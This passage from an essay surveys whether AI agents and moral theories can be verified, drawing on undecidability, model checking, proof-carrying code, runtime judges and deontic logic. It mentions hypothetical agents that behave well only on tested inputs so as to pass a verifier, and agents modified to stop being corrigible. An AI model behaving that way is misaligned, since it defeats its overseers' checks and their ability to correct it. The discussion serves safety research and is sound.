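One of at least two ways to resist this is to insist on a fixed time limit. The bus has less than a second to decide, however complicated the road is. An agent that must answer within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so if it starts afresh with each case, one could in principle check its answer to every text up to that length. The trait is then decidable, provided that a program can tell which answers are harmful. But the check fails for an agent that remembers earlier cases and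 has unlimited memory, because B can then advance by one step per decision while each decision stays quick. So the bus example supports Fox's hope that morality is decidable, but only for agents with limited memory.

The other way to block this proof is to deny that the agent is moral when B never halts. Suppose a man resolves to poison a well if the digits of π ever contain a million sevens in a row. Most people would think badly of him whether or not there is such a run. If we judge agents by what they are prepared to do, the hidden instruction is enough to make the agent not moral, even if B never halts. But this doesn't supply an algorithm for deciding whether an agent is moral. Such an algorithm would still have to recognise a readiness to do harm in any program, however well someone had disguised it.

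### Finite hardware

All of these constructions rely on unlimited time or memory, which real computers lack. It might therefore seem possible to verify an agent by treating it and its hardware as a finite system and checking everything it could do. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this approach also fails, using a theorem that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

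The theorem is about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as the staff of a company and the relation "outranks". A first-order sentence describes a structure using "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". For example, it might describe a company where nobody outranks herself, anyone who outranks a person also outranks everyone below that person, and everybody is outranked by someone. No finite company fits this description, because the chain of superiors would have to end or loop back on itself, but an infinite company could. The denial of the description is therefore true in every finite structure, but not in every infinite one.

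Trakhtenbrot's theorem establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is true in every finite structure. The proof turns a Turing machine into a sentence:

1. For any Turing machine, write a sentence that describes a complete record of its run, laid out as a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each square of tape. The sentence states how the run starts, how each row follows from the row before, and that the machine halts at some point.
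2. If the machine halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true.
3. If the machine never halts, no finite grid contains a complete run, so the sentence is false in every finite structure.
4. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts.

This problem is not even semi-decidable. A search will find a finite counterexample if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm every sentence that has none. The problem becomes semi-decidable when infinite structures count too. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every first-order sentence true in all structures has a proof, so a search through the proofs will eventually confirm any such sentence.

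Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations and the sentence as a safety requirement. An exhaustive search can decide whether the requirement holds for one fixed configuration, although the search may take far too long. No algorithm can decide whether a given requirement holds for all finite configurations.

Both claims are correct, but few people need a guarantee that covers hardware of every size. The matter on Earth limits how large a computer anyone could build, and only finitely many configurations fall below that limit, so the question is decidable for them. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an agent that modifies itself might move to any configuration next, but the agent would still be limited by the matter it could find. The theorem matters more for software that people expect to copy onto ever larger machines and want to certify once. Even then, a particular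 design may have a proof that works for every size, for example one showing that adding a unit to a safe system always leaves it safe.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

For an agent whose program stays the same, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem much as Alfonseca and colleagues do. He treats safety as purely a matter of inputs and outputs, so Fox's objection applies to this part too. The less familiar part of the paper is about agents that change their own programs.

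Here an update rule is a procedure that turns any agent's program into the program of its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that agents with the same behaviour have next versions with the same behaviour. An update preserves an agent's safety status if the old and new versions are both safe or both unsafe. Under this assumption, whether an update preserves an agent's status depends only on the agent's behaviour. If the update rule preserves the status of some agents and changes that of others, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every agent whether its status is preserved.

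Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know an agent is safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers all agents, and the problem may be undecidable only because of the unsafe ones. This is true of the paper's own example of an update, where "safe" stands for answering every question and the updated version answers at most one. If we know that an agent answers every question, we know that its next version won't.

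The conclusion is true of some other updates. Suppose an agent can only draft orders, which go into a locked drawer, and an update connects it to a transmitter that sends whatever it drafts. The updated agent is harmless exactly when it never drafts a harmful order. Deciding this for every possible drafting program is Turing's printing problem again, so no algorithm can do it, even though every such agent is safe before the update.

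Gumbau Mezquita's further claim, that people can have a lasting certificate only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, is too strong. A chess program might revise its strategy every night but be able to output only legal moves. Its play might keep changing forever, yet one proof that the revisions never touch the code that restricts its output would cover every later version. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted updates can avoid the theorem, but counts this as a sacrifice of some capacity for self-improvement. The restriction does sacrifice some of that capacity, but the system can still keep changing.

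The paper makes a similar argument about supervision. If one AI system supervises another, the supervisor has to be verified too, and a third system that verified it would need verifying in turn. Gumbau Mezquita argues that each supervisor must be as general as the system below it, and therefore belongs to a class that no algorithm can verify. But a particular member of that class can be easy to verify. For example, a program that checks written proofs can be short enough for people to examine line by line, even when the proofs are about much more complicated agents.

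A verifier might look only at an agent's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and pass the agent if all of that behaviour is correct. For any such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs agents that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a sound objection to relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that also reads the agent's code, where the rule for behaving badly might be visible.

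### Every agent or one agent

Whether a verification problem is decidable depends on what varies between cases. In the table, "this" marks something that may vary, except in the first row, where everything is fixed.

| Question | What varies | Can one algorithm answer every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Does one given agent do harm in one given situation? | Nothing | Yes, because either "yes" or "no" is correct |
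| Does HaltHarm do harm on this input? | The input | No |
| Does this agent ever do harm? | The agent | No |
| Does this agent always keep to a growing time limit and never do harm? | The agent | No |
| Does this finite system meet this safety requirement? | The system and the requirement | Yes, by exhaustive search |
| Is this safety requirement true of finite systems of every size? | The requirement | No |
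| Will the next version of this safe agent be safe? | The agent | It depends on the update |

An engineer usually has one agent to release and wants to know whether it will ever do harm in any situation. This is a single question about a single agent, so computability theory does not rule out a proof. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If an agent did harm exactly when this machine halted, a proof of the conjecture would prove the agent harmless without a general verifier.

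But a single agent can still escape proof if the axioms people reason from are too weak to settle the question.

### A harmless agent that set theory cannot prove harmless

Almost all of mathematics can be derived from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. An agent could be programmed to list every theorem that follows from these axioms, one by one, and to do harm if it ever finds a contradiction, such as a proof that 0 = 1. Otherwise it only lists theorems.

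1. If ZFC is inconsistent, a contradiction has a finite proof. The agent will reach it eventually and do harm.
2. If ZFC is consistent, there is no contradiction to find, so the agent is harmless.
3. ZFC is strong enough to prove that the agent is harmless exactly when ZFC is consistent. So a proof in ZFC that the agent is harmless would yield a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent.
4. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency.
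5. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent is harmless, but ZFC cannot prove it.

If we also assume that ZFC never proves a false statement about whether a program halts, it cannot prove that the agent does harm either. The statement "this agent never does harm" is then independent of ZFC.

Such an agent can be small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives a history of Turing machines that search for a contradiction in set theory or do something similar. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson's machine of May 2016 had 7,910 states, and Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 later that month. By August 2025 it was down to 432. Four improvements followed within eleven days in October 2026, some made with the help of AI models. The smallest known machine has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, and the proof checker Rocq has verified it. It uses two symbols, so its table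 has at most 430 entries. To turn it into the agent, we only have to replace halting with a harmful act.

The smallest such machine has at least 6 states, because mathematicians have solved the busy beaver problem for up to five, and at most 215, the current record. Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, reported a machine with 192 states, but it searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory. It doesn't break the record, because ZFC can prove New Foundations consistent and can therefore prove that an agent based on this machine is harmless.

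Stronger axioms help in the same way with the original agent. If we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent", the proof that the agent is harmless takes one more line. But the same problem arises for an agent that looks for a contradiction in the enlarged set of axioms.

Refusing to release the original agent on these grounds alone would be odd. If ZFC were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that every agent is harmless, so a proof in ZFC would not show that an agent is harmless. Anyone who accepts such proofs is already relying on the consistency of ZFC, and if ZFC is consistent, this agent is harmless. A more cautious person might accept only proofs from weaker axioms, such as those of basic arithmetic, which could be consistent even if ZFC were not. She could then trust many certified agents and still doubt this one without contradicting herself.

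## What can be verified in restricted settings, and at what cost

Probably the best reason to think that undecidability matters little in practice is that engineers choose which agents to build. An engineer who cannot prove that one design is harmless can try a simpler one, so she never needs a method that works for every possible program. Bridge builders likewise use only shapes whose strength they know how to calculate, so it doesn't matter to them that nobody can work out whether an arbitrary arrangement of girders would hold up a train.

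The approach has worked for some serious software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The core has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the computer-checked proof has about 200,000 lines. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Designers would start from a finite set of components that provably behave well and combine them only in ways that provably preserve the good behaviour. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, each with a proof that it behaves well.

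The argument is weaker for people who don't write the program themselves. The robot guard in the railway case has to judge whatever software the engineer hands over. Companies that train neural networks are in a similar position, because training searches for a program that performs well, and it may be very hard to prove anything about that program. Partly for this reason, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls fully formal verification unrealistic for complete, complex systems, and says formal methods will probably provide only some of the evidence that a system is safe.

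### Three ways to prove a program safe

Model checking examines every state a system can reach. Suppose a hospital cabinet dispenses a painkiller, and its patient must never get a third dose in one day. The relevant facts are how many doses the cabinet has dispensed today (0, 1, 2 or 3), whether a nurse has entered a code, and whether the door is open, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The check goes like this:

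1. List the states the cabinet can start in, and the rules that take it from one state to the next.
2. Write the requirement precisely: the cabinet never reaches a state with three doses.
3. From each starting state, follow every possible transition and record each new state.
4. If a state with three doses turns up, stop. The path to it shows exactly how the failure happens.
5. If no new states turn up, the requirement holds.

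The check always finishes because it has finitely many states to record. It also covers runs of any length, since a cabinet that operates for a century only revisits the same 16 states. But each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so 40 facts can produce more than a trillion.

A sound static analysis reads the program without running it. "Sound" means that it never approves an unsafe program, although it may reject a safe one. One simple kind tracks the range of values that each quantity could have:

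1. Suppose a program calculates a dose as 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, for patients who weigh between 3 and 150 kg. The analysis records that the dose is between 6 and 300 mg.
2. The next line of the program reduces any dose above 200 mg to 200 mg. The range is now 6 to 200 mg.
3. If the safe limit is 250 mg, the analysis approves the program for every patient without trying any particular weight.

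Suppose a program splits 100 mg between two injections, giving x mg in the first and 100 − x mg in the second, so the total is always 100 mg. If the analysis records only that each injection is between 0 and 100 mg, it calculates a total between 0 and 200 mg. With a limit of 150 mg, it rejects the program even though the program is safe. An analysis that also tracked how the two doses are related would accept it, but by Rice's theorem, every analysis that always finishes and never approves a harmful program must reject some harmless ones.

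George Necula and Peter Lee developed a method called proof-carrying code in the 1990s, for people who receive programs from strangers. It makes the developer responsible for finding the proof:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as "the program never writes to the patient's records".
2. The developer sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the program's own text what exactly the proof has to establish.
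4. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line.
5. The recipient runs the program only if every line is correct.

Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. The recipient doesn't have to trust the developer, because a false proof fails the check. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will no longer match it unless the altered program is still safe.

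The robot guard could ask the engineer for such a proof, and the railway could refuse her software if she had none. Keeping her in custody for lacking one would be much harder to justify, because some programs are harmless even though no one could find a proof of it.

### An aircraft that chooses the least bad plan

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to the ethical decisions of an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows plans that comply with the rules of the air. If no plan applies or its current plan fails, it requests new ones from a separate route planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

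The agent chooses between plans using a ranking of concerns. In the general version, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The agent prefers the plan whose gravest violation is less serious. If two plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that level, and if they still tie, it moves down to the next level. It considers only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly, so crashing into one person counts the same as crashing into a crowd.

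In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner of the 2016 paper, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe three scenarios they developed with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The numbers in the table rank the concerns, with 5 the most serious.

| Landing place | Concerns the landing might violate |
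|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent chooses the road because the power lines tie with it at level 4 but add a violation at level 3. In another scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off, and the agent turns left into the runway lights to avoid hitting an airport worker on the right or a manned aircraft ahead.

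In the scenario they formally verified, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require the agent to turn right, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent can turn left, which breaks that rule; return to base, which risks a collision; or make an emergency landing, which violates several concerns. The model checker allowed the intruder to appear or disappear at any moment and covered every order in which the plans might be tried and fail. It explored 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property. The check showed that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated some concern, every other untried plan violated a concern at least as serious.

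This property is a little weaker than it sounds, because an agent that landed among the power lines in the fuel scenario would also have it, since the road and the field with people each involve a violation at level 4 or above. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan, and the 2016 paper reports a proof that it does so "to the best of its beliefs".

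*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes another check from the 2016 work, on an emergency landing with four possible sites. The model checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a public road only when no empty field is available. The check is easy because only 15 combinations include at least one site.

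The phrase "to the best of its beliefs" limits what the theorem guarantees. Suppose the planner labels a field as empty, but children are lying in the long grass. If the agent lands on them, the theorem is still true. The model checker established that the agent correctly applies a given ranking to the labels it receives. Those labels depend on cameras, maps and the route planner, which the proof doesn't cover.

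Other researchers have extended the approach. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet starts from an ethical rule that determines which of several conflicting moral rules takes priority, and derives from it properties to prove about an agent. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes Priya and Rao's logic for duties that extend over time. They tested it with automated theorem provers on a loan-prediction system and on COMPAS, a program US courts have used to predict reoffending.

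### Machines that always halt

The aircraft's choices are easy to check because it has only a few plans. Melo and colleagues want guarantees for neural networks, which have far more possible inputs. They note that many networks always halt, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers with a fixed amount of arithmetic in each. They also assume a "judge", a program that determines whether the network's output is acceptable for a given input. If every input has L binary digits, verifying the network is decidable, because one can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply the judge to each input and output.

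Checking every possible prompt is also far too slow for most purposes. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ steps as a manageable limit. At eight bits per character, there are 2⁸⁰ possible ten-character prompts. A million computers, each checking a billion prompts a second, would need about 38 years to check them all.

They prefer to run the judge while the network is in use. The system releases an output if the judge accepts it, and otherwise substitutes a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, and nobody has to check the inputs in advance.

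This works if the judge is right and always halts. Melo and colleagues concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty. For some tasks, such as writing switch software for railways, no perfect judge exists. A cautious judge could accept only software that comes with a proof, but it would then reject some safe software.

An AI agent typically runs a language model in a loop, using each output to decide what to do next. Each run of the model may halt while the agent goes on forever. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a goal with a time penalty that eventually exceeds any possible reward, so that stopping becomes the better option. The counter is much more convincing, because a penalty only makes an agent stop if it pursues its goal competently, and that competence is one of the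 things people wanted to verify.

Melo and colleagues also say that if it is decidable whether a system halts, its alignment is decidable too. This is true when there are finitely many possible inputs, as in their network example, but halting alone is not enough. Englert and colleagues' linear-time switch software always halts, yet no algorithm can decide in general whether it is harmless. A guarantee of halting makes each case checkable, but covering every case requires either a limit on the inputs or a general proof.

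Gumbau Mezquita objects that the approach of Melo and colleagues verifies only one finite system at a time. He argues that proof-carrying code, limited planning horizons and confining an AI each sacrifice the generality of the system, the speed of verification or the exactness of the guarantee. His description is fair, but how much the sacrifice matters depends on the system. A medicine cabinet, for example, does not need the generality it lacks.

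A corrigible agent is, roughly, one that lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible. But in what he calls a "decidable island", where the question covers only a fixed number of steps, a randomised algorithm can certify safety reasonably quickly.

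A fixed horizon helps when testing an agent by sampling, because without one even a single run might never finish. Suppose an agent has at least a 1% chance of violating a requirement within 1,000 steps. The chance that 459 independent runs of that length all avoid a violation is then below 1%, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.0099. So if all 459 runs avoid a violation, one can be fairly confident that the agent's chance of a violation is under 1%. This result doesn't cover anything after step 1,000, and a 1% chance of disaster would be far too high for many agents. Ruling out a one-in-a-million chance with the same confidence would take about 4.6 million runs.

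### Problems that take too long

A problem restricted enough to be decidable may still take too long to solve. In Stenseke's introductory example, a customer at a salad bar scores each ingredient from −10 to +10 and at first takes everything with a high score. This is quick, because 1,000 ingredients require only 1,000 decisions. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 and taste disgusting together. To be certain of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients have 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 of them, which would take 34 years at one per second.

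Tasting faster doesn't help much as the number of ingredients grows. At a billion salads a second, trying every combination of 50 ingredients takes 13 days, and 60 ingredients take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, but it would take about 90 ingredients to reach that figure.) An aid agency choosing among 30 projects, some of which undermine each other, has the same problem with much more at stake.

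Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of tractable decision problems. NP is the class of decision problems where every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check this quickly. Suppose a salad's taste is the sum of a score for each ingredient and a score for each pair. With 30 ingredients, there are 30 + 435 = 465 scores. The question "is there a salad that scores at least 50?" is in NP because anyone can check a proposed salad by adding up its scores.

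A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Finding the best salad from a table of scores like this one is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm for it exists if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe. If the customer has no table and can only learn how a combination tastes by trying it, she would have to try every salad even if P and NP were the same, because any one she left out might be the best.

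Stenseke finds difficulties of this kind in all three main traditions of moral philosophy. For consequentialists, one source is the number of possible plans, since someone with ten options each day has 10³⁰ plans for the next thirty days. A second source is predicting an act's probable effects, because causes interact. A third is acting in a changing world that one can only partly observe.

Deontological theories judge acts by rules and duties. Checking one act against one simple rule is quick, but Stenseke argues that these theories face the same difficulty when rules are general, when they have to be combined logically, when someone has to settle what their words mean, and when the right act depends on what other people making the same calculation will do. Even when every fact is simply true or false, finding out whether an agent can satisfy a long list of conditional duties at once is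 a standard NP-hard problem.

Virtue ethics judges acts by the character they express, and Stenseke treats acquiring a virtue as learning from experience. A virtuous agent may act quickly, but learning the virtue can take far more examples than is practical.

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but this conclusion needs several qualifications. Some of the supporting results concern undecidable problems and don't depend on whether P and NP differ.

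NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows across all possible inputs, but many particular inputs are easy. If each ingredient clashed only with its neighbours on the counter, an algorithm could find the best salad by going along the counter once. An aid agency could also choose quickly among projects that mostly don't affect each other. A machine might therefore choose perfectly in every case it met, even though it would fail on others.

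The conclusion also depends on the moral theory. If the only duty were never to open a certain valve, a perfect moral machine would be trivial to build. Stenseke's results apply to theories that require agents to find the best option or to reason correctly from complicated rules. They also apply to people, who are slower than computers at most of these calculations. Many philosophers think nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On that view, a machine that does as well as it can in the time available might do nothing wrong, although deciding how best to use that time can itself be a hard problem. The results do support the claim that no machine or person could carry out the most demanding theories exactly in every case.

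Verifying an agent can take even more computation than acting well. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects results on this. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard). For an idealised version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, verification is complete for EXPSPACE, a class whose problems can require memory that grows exponentially with the length of the input. No fast algorithm for this verification can exist, whether or not P equals NP. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems are easy to verify.

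### Looking further or looking wider

An agent that can't calculate everything has to decide what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) study this choice in *Bounded Morality*. An agent's "breadth" is the number of people, groups and relationships it tracks separately, and its "depth" is the number of steps into the future it considers. In their simplest model, an agent with breadth b and depth H needs αb + βbHᵖ units of resources, where α, β and p are constants, and this total has to stay within a fixed budget.

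With all three constants equal to 1 and a budget of 120, an agent that tracks 10 things can look 11 steps ahead. One that tracks 20 can look 5 steps ahead, and one that tracks 40 only 2.

Kanwal and colleagues use a small simulation of content moderation to illustrate what an agent can lose. Two extremists influence a "connector", who influences two moderates. Sanctioning an account immediately makes it less polarised but causes resentment, which fades slowly and spreads through the network. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Values closer to zero are better.

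| How far ahead the moderator looks | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, because this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. One who looks ten steps ahead foresees the resentment spreading and leaves the connector alone, which is better in the long run. Kanwal and colleagues call the loss from the short-sighted choice, about 0.32, "moral regret". A moderator who can't tell the connector from the extremists suffers the same loss however far ahead she looks, because she has to treat all three alike.

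They also describe moral theories as strategies for allocating limited computation. Utilitarianism covers many people but uses simple reasoning about them. Contractualism, which asks whether an act can be justified to each person it affects, suits a small group and long deliberation. Virtue ethics relies on habits formed earlier and requires almost no calculation at the time. So two people with the same values might disagree because one thinks about more people and the other about more distant consequences.

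This is a plausible explanation of some disagreements, but the model assumes that total welfare is the correct standard. A Kantian who refuses to lie isn't usually trying to save time on a welfare calculation, and would still refuse with unlimited time to calculate. Kanwal and colleagues call their descriptions of the theories caricatures and say they aren't trying to decide which theory is true. Their simplest cost formula also leaves out the number of alternative plans an agent has to compare, which is what makes the salad bar case so slow to compute. Two options at each of 30 steps give more than a billion plans.

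### Having the right specification

A proof that a system meets its specification is only useful if the specification describes what people want. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised this problem in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), a well-known attack on program verification. They mainly argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a program, which is usually long and dull.

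Proof checkers have largely resolved that complaint, since a short program can now check the dull proof and people only need to trust that program. But De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that the step from an informal intention to a formal program must itself be informal. No proof checker can help with that step, because it has no formal statement of the intention to compare with the specification.

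In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer identified another gap. A proof about a program concerns an abstract object, but a physical computer flies the aircraft, and it can overheat or have a faulty chip. One can prove that the program will do what it should if the hardware behaves as described, but finding out whether the hardware does so takes observation and testing.

Dennis and Fisher give an example of a wrong specification from their own work. They programmed a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology about acts with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and gave lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

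Suppose there is a fire at night, and people can't see to leave unless the lights are on. Evacuating with the lights on has a total value of +9, but having the lights on counts as a bad consequence and is the means by which people get to safety. The doctrine therefore forbids this plan, and the home would not evacuate.

The reasoning program worked as designed, and each number and rule looks sensible on its own. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against relying on the people affected to approve a system's values, since most of those people would have approved these values. The researchers who built the system couldn't agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that the bad consequence is no longer the means of escape.

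They recommend two separate checks. One is whether the program correctly applies the ethical theory it has been given. They made this check for a robot that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and showed that it broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other option broke the first or second. They say this doesn't show that anyone should want a robot to follow those laws.

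The other check uses scenarios where people already agree on the right answer, such as "if there is a fire, the home evacuates, whether it is day or night". A model checker can test that requirement against every combination of background facts in the model, and would find the failure at night. But it can only test scenarios that people think of, and the smart home's designers had not expected the price of electricity to matter in a fire.

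## Whether a moral theory can be verified

The smart home applied the doctrine of double effect as its designers intended, and they suspected the values they had given it, though someone else might suspect the doctrine itself. Checking a moral theory, as opposed to a program that follows it, means establishing that the theory never contradicts itself, that it gives a verdict in every case, and that its verdicts are right. Logicians call the first two properties consistency and completeness. A theory can have both and still give wrong verdicts, as the theory that every act is permissible does.

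### Searching for contradictions

Suppose someone writes a moral theory as a list of first-order sentences. A search through the list's consequences will find any contradiction, but it will run forever if the list is consistent. Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is consistent.

Another search can confirm that many theories are consistent. It looks for a model, which is an imaginary world where every sentence on the list is true. Sentences that are true together cannot contradict each other, so even one small model proves the theory consistent. Running both searches side by side eventually settles every theory that is inconsistent or has a finite model. However, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can tell in general whether a finite model exists.

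The theories that neither search can settle are consistent but true only in infinite worlds, such as a theory that requires an endless line of generations. No algorithm can recognise every such theory as consistent.

Whether a theory counts as inconsistent also depends on the facts that go in with it. Glendinning (2008), in *On Incompleteness, Inconsistency and Moral Dilemmas*, a student dissertation, discusses a borrower who honestly took equal loans from two people, Pico and Young. Her income then falls, and she has exactly enough to repay one of them. The usual derivation of a contradiction goes like this:

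1. She ought to repay Pico.
2. She ought to repay Young.
3. She cannot repay both.
4. If someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. So the borrower ought to repay both.
5. People can do whatever they ought to do. So she can repay both, which contradicts step 3.

The rule "repay your debts" leads to a contradiction only when combined with the borrower's finances and the general principles in steps 4 and 5. Some philosophers reject the principle in step 4, so they see the case as unfortunate but not contradictory. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The debt rule passes this test because there is a possible world where nobody's income ever falls. The test is weak for people who have to use the rule in this world. A stronger test would require the theory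 to stay consistent in every situation that could arise.

### How the choice of logic matters

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The standard version joins whole sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and adds the phrase "it ought to be that", which Gabbay and Straßer's *Reactive standard deontic logic* identifies with an operator that logicians call KD. Something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world, and there is always at least one ideal world. So "you ought to tell her" and "you ought not to tell her" cannot both be true, because you would have to both tell her and not tell her in the same ideal world.

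Standard deontic logic is decidable. If a list of sentences with n symbols has a model, it has one with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so a program can check whether the list has a model by trying every model up to that size. Stenseke reports that this problem is PSPACE-complete for several closely related logics, which means that it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known algorithms can take exponential time.

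This logic can express "everyone ought to keep every promise" only by listing the promises. If three people have made five promises each, that takes fifteen sentences. A population of unknown size requires the quantifiers "all" and "some". Goble, in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic*, thinks an adequate deontic logic probably has to include them, along with action and time. Such a logic contains first-order logic, so by Church's theorem no algorithm can decide which of its theories are consistent.

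Moral vocabulary alone can also make a theory undecidable. First-order logic is decidable if its only predicates describe one thing at a time, such as "is a doctor". Saul Kripke proved in 1962 that adding operators for possibility and necessity makes this restricted logic undecidable, and his method also works for permission. "It is permissible that x lends and y borrows" relates x to y, and relations between pairs are enough to make first-order logic undecidable.

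Some logics of joint action are undecidable even without the quantifiers "all" and "some". Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each control one gate of a dam, and a village floods if at least two gates are open. If Ann and Ben open theirs, together they see to it that the village floods, whatever Carl does, but neither does so alone. A logic must be able to express this distinction if it is to describe what groups are responsible for. The best-known logic that can is STIT, short for "seeing to it that".

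Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence of group STIT is consistent when there are three or more agents. If the logic mentions only individuals, the problem is decidable. Their proof, for three agents, works roughly as follows:

1. Picture each possible outcome as a point in a three-dimensional grid, with Ann's choice, Ben's choice and Carl's choice as its coordinates.
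2. "Ben and Carl see to it that A" is true at a point if A is true all along the line through that point on which only Ann's choice varies.
3. Logicians already had a logic, called S5³, for statements about what is true along such lines, and knew it to be undecidable.
4. Every sentence of S5³ translates into a sentence about what pairs of agents see to. A program that could check group STIT for consistency would therefore decide S5³ as well, which is impossible.

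The grid can be infinite because the logic sets no limit on how many options each person has. With a fixed limit, a program could check every case.

### When Gödel's theorem applies

In logic, a theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Gödel's theorem rules out completeness only for consistent theories that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Some moral theories don't meet these conditions. For example, if McDowell is right that a kind person's knowledge can't be stated as a formula, then that knowledge is not a list of axioms, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

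Other theories contain too little arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. *Gödel Incompleteness and the Black Hole Information Paradox* (2007), a physics paper, gives elementary geometry and Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, as examples of complete theories. A utilitarian who only adds up whole units of welfare needs no more than Presburger arithmetic. Calculating expected welfare requires multiplying probabilities by values, but Gödel's theorem still need not apply, because Alfred Tarski proved that the first-order theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete. Gödel's theorem does apply if the theory can also define the whole numbers. A utilitarian who multiplies average welfare by the number of people, for populations of every possible size, uses enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply.

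Even then, the sentence that the theory cannot prove or disprove may have nothing to do with ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that Gödel's sentence G attributes a property to all whole numbers. Suppose a theory says that an act is wrong exactly if it opens a certain valve, and we add the axioms of arithmetic. The enlarged theory is incomplete, but the sentences it cannot prove or disprove are about numbers. If we know whether an act opens the valve, we can still derive whether the act is wrong.

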